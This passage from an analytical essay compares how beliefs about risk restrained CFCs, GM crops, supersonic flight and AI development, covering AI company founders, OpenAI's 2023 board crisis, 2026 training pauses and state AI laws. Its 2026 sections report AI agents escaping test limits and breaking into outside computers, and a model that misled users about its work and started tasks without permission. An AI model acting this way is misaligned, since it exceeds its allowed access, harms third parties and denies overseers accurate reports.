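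The German company Bayer's purchase of Monsanto in 2018 provides a rough test, because it made Europe's largest seller of farm chemicals the world's largest seller of modified seeds. If the interests of European companies had been the main obstacle, Europe should then have begun to relax its rules for the older modified crops, but it has not. Since 2015 member states have been able to forbid cultivation without giving evidence of harm, and more than half have done so for all or part of their territory. Spain and Portugal still grow almost all of Europe's modified maize. Europe nevertheless imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, because farmers depend on it and shoppers rarely see it on a label.

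European governments have been more willing to relax the rules for new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the older, stricter law covered plants made with these techniques. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The Parliament's environment committee backed it in January 2026.

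The deal exempts plants from most of the law on modified organisms if they have a limited number of genetic changes of a kind that conventional breeding could have produced. Their seeds must carry a label, but food made from them need not. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides do not qualify, which excludes the main traits that made Monsanto's fortune. Plant breeders and the main farmers' organisations wanted the change, while organic producers and environmental groups opposed it. In this case too, new beliefs and new interests appeared at the same time, since many scientists argued that the edited plants were no riskier than ordinary ones, and many European breeders hoped to sell them.

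### The American supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the United States government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic passenger aircraft, which Boeing was to build. Tests over Oklahoma City in 1964 showed how much people disliked sonic booms. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, and larger environmental groups later joined the campaign. Boeing, the trade unions and President Nixon supported the aircraft, but the Senate voted 51 to 46 in March 1971 to stop paying for it.

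Congress was warned only that month that such aircraft might damage the ozone layer, so the warning can't have done much to start the opposition. Noise and cost mattered more. Many economists doubted that the aircraft would ever make money, and airlines were unwilling to pay for its development. The British and French governments paid for Concorde, which airlines flew from 1976 to 2003, but only their two national airlines bought it. Opponents of the American aircraft had an unusual advantage because they only had to persuade Congress to stop spending. Banning a product that a company could finance itself would have been harder.

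In 1973 the United States also banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. In June 2025 President Trump ordered aviation officials to repeal that ban, while a new company, Boom Supersonic, was trying to develop a quieter aircraft.

### The cases compared

In the cases where an industry objected, an organised group had taken up the fear before governments imposed the main restrictions. That was not always true where no industry objected. The contrast suggests that organised support matters more when an industry opposes restrictions, but it does not prove this, because fears that attract such support may also be more plausible.

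Leaded petrol shows what can happen when no powerful group backs a warning. Doctors and scientists warned in 1925 that it would slowly poison the public, but the companies that made the lead additive, including DuPont, won the argument. In the 1970s, the United States required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel. By then car makers needed it, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet new pollution limits. The evidence of harm had also improved.

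The table shows when each fear arose among people who tried to act on it. It includes two cases, French reactors and the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents failed.

| Technology | When the belief arose | Strong group that took it up | Main opponents of restraint | What was restrained | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in sprays | 1974 | Environmental groups, then makers of household products in 1975 | DuPont and other CFC makers | Most CFC sprays in the United States | Yes |
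| CFCs in other uses | 1974, and more widely after 1985 | Environmental groups, then DuPont in 1986 | DuPont until 1986, then European makers | Almost all production | Yes |
| American reactors | Early 1970s | Environmental groups and local campaigns in the 1970s | Utilities and reactor makers | New reactors, largely because of cost | Mostly, with few built since |
| German reactors | Early 1970s | Greens in 1980, Social Democrats in 1986 | Utilities, and the centre-right until 2011 | All reactors | Yes, as of 2026 |
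| French reactors | Early 1970s | None with enough power | State electricity company and government | Very little | No lasting restraint |
| Modified crops in Europe | Mid-1990s | Environmental groups in 1996, supermarkets in 1998–99 | Seed companies and the American government | New approvals and most cultivation | Mostly, with looser rules agreed for some edited plants |
| American supersonic airliner | Mid-1960s | Citizens League in 1967, then larger environmental groups | Boeing, unions and President Nixon | Public funding, then supersonic flight over land | The project never resumed, but the flight ban is under challenge |
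| Gene splicing | 1971 | Leading biologists in 1974 | Few at first, later companies and scientific societies | Certain experiments | No, rules relaxed from about 1979 |
| American biological weapons | 1960s | None outside government, though scientific advisers argued for it | Joint Chiefs of Staff | The whole offensive programme | Yes, despite Soviet cheating |
| Geoengineering experiments | After 1974 | Saami Council and environmental groups in 2021 | Some researchers | Outdoor tests | Weakening since 2025 |
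| Vaccine challenge trials | 1970s | Review boards after 1974 | No organised industry | Most trials that infect volunteers | Largely |
| Mirror bacteria | 1992, and again around 2019–22 | Open Philanthropy from 2019, a dedicated fund later | Few | Attempts to create them | So far, but untested |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1949 | None with enough power | Military chiefs and some scientists | Nothing | No restraint |

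## Beliefs about risk inside the AI companies

Several of the leading AI companies were founded partly because their founders were afraid of AI, which was not true of DuPont and CFCs. The founders believed AI might be catastrophic before they had anything to sell, and some of them still run the companies. If beliefs about risk can restrain a technology from inside an industry, they ought to do so in AI.

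### Founders who feared what they were building

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. A year later Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AI, and Elon Musk, who later said he had invested to keep an eye on the field. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders asked it to set up an ethics board. But fear was only one of their motives. Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines for years and hoped they would make scientific discoveries.

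Fear played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others founded OpenAI that December. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the founders thought a nonprofit was the most trustworthy structure for building AGI, in contrast to Google's commercial laboratory. Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER*, which opposed a later plan to weaken the nonprofit, quotes OpenAI's Articles of Incorporation, under which AGI should benefit "all of humanity" and not serve anyone's private gain.

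A private email is better evidence of what someone believes than a company's website, but Altman was writing to Musk, a rich man who feared AI and whose support he wanted. In later emails, OpenAI's founders often argued for things that fit both their fears about AI and their own interests. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the organisation got closer to building AI. Secrecy could keep dangerous methods from careless developers, but it also suited an organisation that would later sell its models. In 2017 Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reminded him that he had feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and objected that his plan could allow him to become a dictator himself.

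These emails became public through Musk's dispute with OpenAI. He left its board in 2018, founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023, and sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk agreed in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm to attract investors. The case also made Brockman's work journals public, including a 2017 entry in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

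In May 2026, the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted this and dismissed his claims, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The verdict left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Competition with Google, which had been a reason to found OpenAI as a nonprofit, became a reason to take investors' money. OpenAI's investors and employees then had a large stake in its growth, whatever they believed about the risks of AI.

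Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that they hoped to reduce the risk from the whole industry by showing that careful development was possible and letting market forces push other companies to copy it. He published this account as Anthropic's chief executive, five years after the founding and eleven days after the company sold shares to the public. But he had studied the risks well before Anthropic existed, and in 2016 he co-wrote a widely read paper on how AI systems might cause accidents.

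### Whether the fear sped up what it warned against

The belief that AI was dangerous helped create at least two of the companies racing to build it. People who feared AI funded DeepMind, which Google bought. Fear of Google's lead then contributed to the founding of OpenAI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to release a rival. A disagreement within OpenAI, partly about safety, led to the founding of Anthropic, which became another strong competitor.

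Amodei partly accepts this criticism. He writes that Anthropic has more influence over other companies' safety practices when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's approach pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Zvi adds that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

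The usual defence, that somebody else would have built the same systems, is plausible for the underlying technology. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google demonstrated a capable chatbot in 2021. But Google had not released that chatbot to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic also had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and held it back, partly, it has said, to avoid starting a race. Without OpenAI, the rush of investment would probably have started later, though nobody can say how much later.

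The defence also treats each company's decision separately. Suppose three companies founded out of fear built a dangerous system in 2023, 2024 and 2025 respectively, and the first company without such fears would have built it in 2030. Without the fastest company, the system would have arrived one year later. Removing either of the others would not have changed the date. All three founders can therefore say truthfully that staying out would have made little difference. But if none of them had started a company, the system would have arrived seven years later. The argument that others will do it anyway is partly true because earlier founders acted on it.

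Several of these people would probably have gone into AI even without any fear of it, which would have made the real delay smaller. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought it could speed up medical research.

The founders' fears may also have made the resulting systems safer. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. In a clearer example from September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Zvi welcomes both promises but says neither company has given evaluators quite the access it described. Whether such improvements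 outweigh the years lost depends on how dangerous the systems are and how much safer the practices make them.

### The board against everyone else

OpenAI's founders did not want investors to control AGI, so they kept the company under a nonprofit board that had no duty to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four were Sutskever, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, who lost his position as chairman and resigned from the company that evening.

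Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory, and to hire any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for the new laboratory unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

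The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, and no vote or court overruled them, but they could not make anyone work there. The employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. They could also organise easily, because a few hundred colleagues could see who had signed the letter, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving. Many may also have liked Altman or believed that he was the right person to build AGI safely.

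If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept OpenAI's name and the legal right to its models while most of its researchers went to build similar ones at Microsoft. So the board probably could not have slowed the technology much. OpenAI's directors were formally independent, like the judges who took the economics course, but they depended on researchers who could leave for another company.

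### Whether safety was the reason

The directors' only public explanation at the time was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Emmett Shear, whom they appointed as interim chief executive, said they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the new board's March 2024 summary, the firm found a breakdown in trust and concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to Altman's removal. OpenAI did not publish the full review, and by then the company had an interest in treating the matter as closed.

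Sutskever's testimony in the Musk case also suggests that distrust played a part in Altman's removal. In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

Other evidence suggests that fear of AI still mattered. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In the month before his removal, Altman had objected to a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. During the crisis, executives told the directors that the company might collapse, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival known for caution, which they would hardly have considered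 if their only concern had been Altman's personal conduct.

The two explanations could both be true. The directors may have removed Altman for dishonesty, as they said, and thought dishonesty mattered so much because AI was dangerous. Directors might tolerate some dishonesty from the chief executive of a company whose product is harmless, but if they think the product could kill millions of people, they need to be able to trust what he tells them about it.

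However, the directors never made a safety argument to the staff, so the episode does not show that financial interests outweigh such arguments. Employees heard, without examples, that their boss had been less than candid, and they had a weekend to decide whether to give up a great deal of money. A detailed argument about safety might have persuaded some of them.

People who worried about risk continued to lose influence at OpenAI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that year OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said it dropped that plan in 2025 after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company then became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, under a foundation whose stake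 was worth about $130 billion at the time. The state officials could succeed where the directors had failed because OpenAI needed their cooperation to complete the restructuring, and employees could not pressure them by threatening to leave for Microsoft.

### Promises to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both once promised to hold back in certain circumstances. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to help it instead, if that project came close to building AGI first. Anthropic went further in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, by promising to pause the training of more powerful models if it did not have the necessary safety measures ready.

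A promise to slow down can be hard to keep under commercial pressure. A magazine feature reposted by Readwise describes Anthropic's position in early 2025. The company was days from releasing a new model, its competitors were rushing out their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. He had in effect promised to be willing to slow down, but the feature calls this a bad moment to "tap the brakes".

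In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relied instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its safety framework in 2025, which allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

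Anthropic's leaders still feared AI. A month earlier, Amodei had published a 38-page essay warning that superhuman AI could cause civilisation-level damage without quick and intelligent intervention (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Someone who thinks AI may be catastrophic can still oppose a pause by one company if they expect less careful rivals to continue. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause. The exception also protected Anthropic's revenue, so it is unclear from the policy change whether fear of rivals or concern for profit mattered more.

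### The pauses of 2026

Between April and September 2026, AI agents at both companies repeatedly escaped the limits of their tests, and some broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies then slowed parts of their work, although neither had made a binding promise to do so.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 January | Amodei warns of civilisation-level damage |
| 24 February | Anthropic's policy without the pause pledge takes effect |
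| 20 July | OpenAI discovers its most serious incident |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it paused riskier training and some outside tests for several weeks |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 11 September | Press reports that Altman has discussed a voluntary pause with staff |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
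| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another incident |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 19 November | Anthropic sells shares to the public |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed its next model until January |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it moved resources to safety. The September pause was broader but lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

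In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He named this goal after "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by AI company employees, and linked to the letter. His three steps were embedded evaluators at every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. He distinguished pacing from a halt, since companies would continue to train models. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The companies took the argument into politics by lobbying for new laws and signing a voluntary accord at the White House that month.

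GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at writing and at completing long tasks without help. However, it more often misled users about what it had and had not done, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. It also started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) also describes failures on safety and honesty. OpenAI gave up the release but planned to train the underlying model further and use it for later members of the GPT-6 series.

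Anthropic's delay in November affected development more directly, postponing pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The company also barred new models that advance the frontier from helping to improve later ones until 14 days after training. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The ban targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then improves its successor even faster. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for part of it.

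### What the order of events rules out

Long-held beliefs about AI risk cannot alone explain when the companies paused. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement that named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. That month, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that future systems would have "power beyond any technology yet created", according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Their companies did not stop training their main models because of this. Musk signed a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and he founded xAI the same year.

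Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not deceive people or act independently to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave, and researchers can learn from them. The argument is reasonable, but it also excused Anthropic from slowing down while it was catching up with OpenAI.

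New evidence explains the timing better. OpenAI paused in August, within a month of discovering an incident in July. It paused again in September, on the day of another incident, and resumed once it had made repairs. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first is the July incident, because he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet. The second is that AI had been making AI development much faster since the summer.

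Before July, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly for AI, and Anthropic wanted governments to have the authority to intervene when companies deployed dangerous systems. In September he extended his concern to the pace of the whole industry. The incidents therefore seem to have strengthened and redirected a belief he already held.

A company can stop work after an accident without fearing a catastrophe. Uber suspended its self-driving car tests in March 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and did not resume them on public roads until December. That pause was much longer than any at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. A company with no fear of catastrophe might well have done what OpenAI did in August and September if its software had broken into other people's computers.

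OpenAI would also have been worried about lawsuits when it paused training in September. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause covered agents that could use outside tools, and OpenAI cut off their internet access before it resumed training. A cautious lawyer would have advised roughly the same steps. Legal exposure and new evidence of risk both began with the incidents, so the timing of the pause doesn't show which of them led to it.

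Legal exposure explains other decisions less well. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. Amodei has argued that new safety laws should not weaken companies' liability for harm, even when companies comply with those laws. A chief executive concerned mainly with lawsuits would have asked for the opposite. He would also have had little reason to delay a model when no incident had occurred, and Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay.

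Public pressure from employees came too late to explain the August pause. In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about AI. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that after this and other warnings, Altman told staff about a possible joint pause. The next day Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), so the discussion may have begun before Coxon left. Employees could also have pressed for the August pause in private.

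The open letter is further evidence that staff influenced Amodei's language and perhaps his decision to publish, though his link to it does not show that he would have stayed silent without it. He had good reason to listen to staff. By his own account, recruits care about safety practices, and OpenAI's crisis in 2023 had shown that employees have power over a company's leaders when they threaten to leave. Most of OpenAI's employees used that power to restore a chief executive whose return also protected their shares. The employees behind the letter wanted their companies to grow more cautiously, which would more likely reduce the value of their shares than raise it. Employees are influential in both cases, but their financial interests alone do not predict which side they will take.

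### Whether the pauses paid

Critics have suggested several ways in which caution could make money. One is that OpenAI was short of computing power, so using fewer chips for training would free some for customers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan in September because of heavy demand. But the shortage followed the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it can hardly explain a pause that OpenAI had announced in August. A company that only wanted to free up chips would also not have needed to single out agents that use tools, as OpenAI did later in September.

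Some also suggest that Anthropic's warnings were advertising, because a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful. The company was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between calling for a slowdown and asking investors to pay for growth. The blogger Alberto mentions the view that the essay was "a marketing ploy" in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He takes Amodei's worries at face value, because he thinks the proposal has problems whether or not the worries are sincere.

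Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model eleven days after raising $81.3 billion, when it no longer needed investors' money. Talk about danger may attract investors, but a delay is unlikely to impress them, and the timing counts against the idea that it was part of the sales pitch. The timing also fits a company that expected investors to dislike the news. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that the shares rose about 8 per cent, to $98.85, on the morning of the announcement. They could have risen for other reasons, but investors did not seem to regard the delay as a disaster.

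The delay may still do serious competitive harm. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is nearly half the lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding ability. OpenAI also says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Only the companies know how much revenue they lost, and they have an interest in making the loss sound large.

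Anthropic also gained from the delay. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and moved dozens of engineers from improving models to protecting and monitoring them. Better security makes it harder for outsiders to steal an expensive model. A company with no concern for humanity could have found this worthwhile, though it would probably have tried to do the work without delaying its next product.

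A law that slowed everyone down could be even more valuable to a company already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that such rules would let the leading companies write the law and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei's waiting periods apply to frontier models, so they would restrict Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, but those companies can also best afford the lawyers and testers the rules would require.

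Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. They wanted to limit how much smarter than people AI may become and to relax the limits as safety methods improve. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, observes that Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's leaders worry more about how far ahead of people it gets. OpenAI also argued that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind. Both companies resemble the firm in the earlier example that prefers a strict law to taking precautions alone, though each has now taken some precautions alone.

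### Belief and evidence together

The incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than the beliefs its leaders had held for a decade, but belief may have affected how the leaders interpreted the incidents. Amodei saw an early version of something that could cause a catastrophe, while someone who thought of AI as ordinary software would have seen a security failure with little lasting damage. He wrote that every leading company should act as if it had happened to them. Both the incidents and the belief may have been necessary for the August and September pauses, although the example of Uber suggests that the incidents might have been enough without the belief.

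Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence in this history that belief can slow development from inside a company. No incident immediately preceded it, no law required it and at least one strong competitor did not wait. The delay is also consistent with Anthropic's February policy of being willing to pause only when it had a significant lead. Alberto thought in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch up. A company whose lead can absorb a six-week delay may act on a fear that it would have to ignore if it were behind.

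Hassabis feared AI as early as anyone and supported Amodei's September proposal, yet Google continued to release new models that autumn. He runs a division of a much larger company, so he may have lacked the authority to stop, or Google's own tests may have produced less alarming evidence. Amodei has more control over Anthropic, and he told readers in November that if he and his colleagues came to believe AI could not be built safely, they "would stop". Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks they would recognise this if it were true. They would also have to recognise it while running a company whose shareholders had just invested $81.3 billion in its growth.

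## Belief and lobbying in the making of AI law

When Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, Google was free to continue and did. A law could have slowed both companies. California is an unusually good example of what it takes to pass one, because its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 and signed another a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and two of the three groups that sponsored the first also sponsored the second. The second bill differed from the first, although its backers' beliefs about the danger had hardly changed.

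### Two Californian bills

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as an attack that kills many people. The law Newsom signed, SB 53, mostly requires companies to publish what they are doing about such risks (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
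|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Before release | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Who must comply | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | For most duties, developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million a year |

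SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $50 million for a first violation if the computing power for the model cost $500 million. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computing used to train them, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

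The objection about size applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed. That law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and excuses companies with lower revenue from most of its duties. A crude threshold does less damage in a law that only requires a report than in one that can block a release. But if that is why he signed SB 53, the weight of the duties mattered more to him than the method of selecting models.

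SB 53 also faced less opposition than SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) listed Google, Meta, OpenAI, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the opponents of SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it, according to Fortune (2024). By September 2025, the official list of SB 53's opponents had eight business and trade associations and no AI developer. The 48 supporters included unions, the California Democratic Party and the University of California, and Anthropic had just endorsed the bill.

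The list may overstate how far the companies had moved. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the eight opponents, and a company can let its trade association make an unpopular argument for it.

National politics had also changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to federal work on AI safety, but by the time he signed SB 53, Donald Trump was president. Newsom's signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, stressed the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. We therefore cannot tell from the two bills how much of Newsom's change was due to lighter duties, weaker opposition or the new president. His 2024 veto does show that a governor can accept a warning of catastrophe and still reject a law based on it.

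### Persuaded companies or weaker bills

A company can change sides without changing its mind. In the earlier example, a company worth 100 opposed a strict law because its directors thought it had only a 5 per cent chance of ruin without one, for an expected value of 95. Suppose legislators instead offer a law that costs the company 1 and lowers the chance of ruin to 4 per cent. The company's expected value is then

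0.96 × 99 = 95.04.

The directors now slightly prefer the law to no law, although their estimate of the danger is the same as before.

In 2024, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but only after legislators had adopted many of its proposed amendments (Anthropic, 2024). The amendments removed a planned agency and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Several newspapers described Anthropic as a supporter of the bill, though it wrote in the same letter that it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs and still had concerns about audits and injunctions.

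However, weaker duties do not explain why Anthropic and its competitors disagreed about the amended bill. Google and OpenAI opposed it even though, as Anthropic noted in its letter, they had already adopted safety policies similar to those the bill required. Compliance should therefore not have cost them much more than it would have cost Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders may have been more worried about AI, or may have expected customers and recruits to reward a company with a reputation for caution.

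SB 53 requires less than Anthropic wanted in 2024. In its letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little except public disapproval. It wanted a stronger incentive, such as greater liability. SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own published policies but lets them decide how strict those policies are. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. These low requirements made the bill easier to pass, but they also meant that large companies did not have to change much.

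New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provisions after legislators had passed it. The version they approved in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, is still stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

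California took up audits again in 2026, and one of its new laws, AB 1405, mainly concerns the auditors. The mid-2025 version analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out any AI audit mandated by another state law. This could make future audits more trustworthy, but it does not itself oblige developers to have one.

The governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act only after the states gave up the power to block a model's release, so AI companies' acceptance of these laws is poor evidence that anyone had persuaded them. Amodei's proposals in late 2026 are better evidence, because they included mandatory waiting periods before a new model could help improve later ones. Neither law contains such a rule, and no legislator had to weaken a bill to get him to propose it, although it would also have slowed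 Anthropic's competitors.

### Who supplies the evidence

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with two other scholars. Their June 2025 report found growing evidence that AI could help people hack computers or make biological weapons. It recommended greater transparency, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations. The experts clearly influenced the bill, but Newsom had chosen them after deciding that SB 1047 went too far, so their advice may have been moderate partly because of whom he chose.

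Demanding better evidence can also be a way to delay a law. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares some current arguments about AI with those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies once used. It also criticises a 2024 article that called for evidence-based AI policy, because five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had not disclosed their ties to companies. Readers therefore could not take those ties into account when judging the article, although the ties do not make it wrong.

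In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what companies and others tell federal agencies about AI. Anyone can send a written comment when an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Tran and colleagues found 40 such requests about AI, from 10 agencies, that had led to a government response. They collected 13,698 comments and removed short ones, duplicates and mass mailings, leaving 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations. In a check against about 100 comments they had marked by hand, roughly four in five of the citations the model found were correct.

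They thought companies might overwhelm officials with technical information, but companies cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Their estimates imply the following for a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
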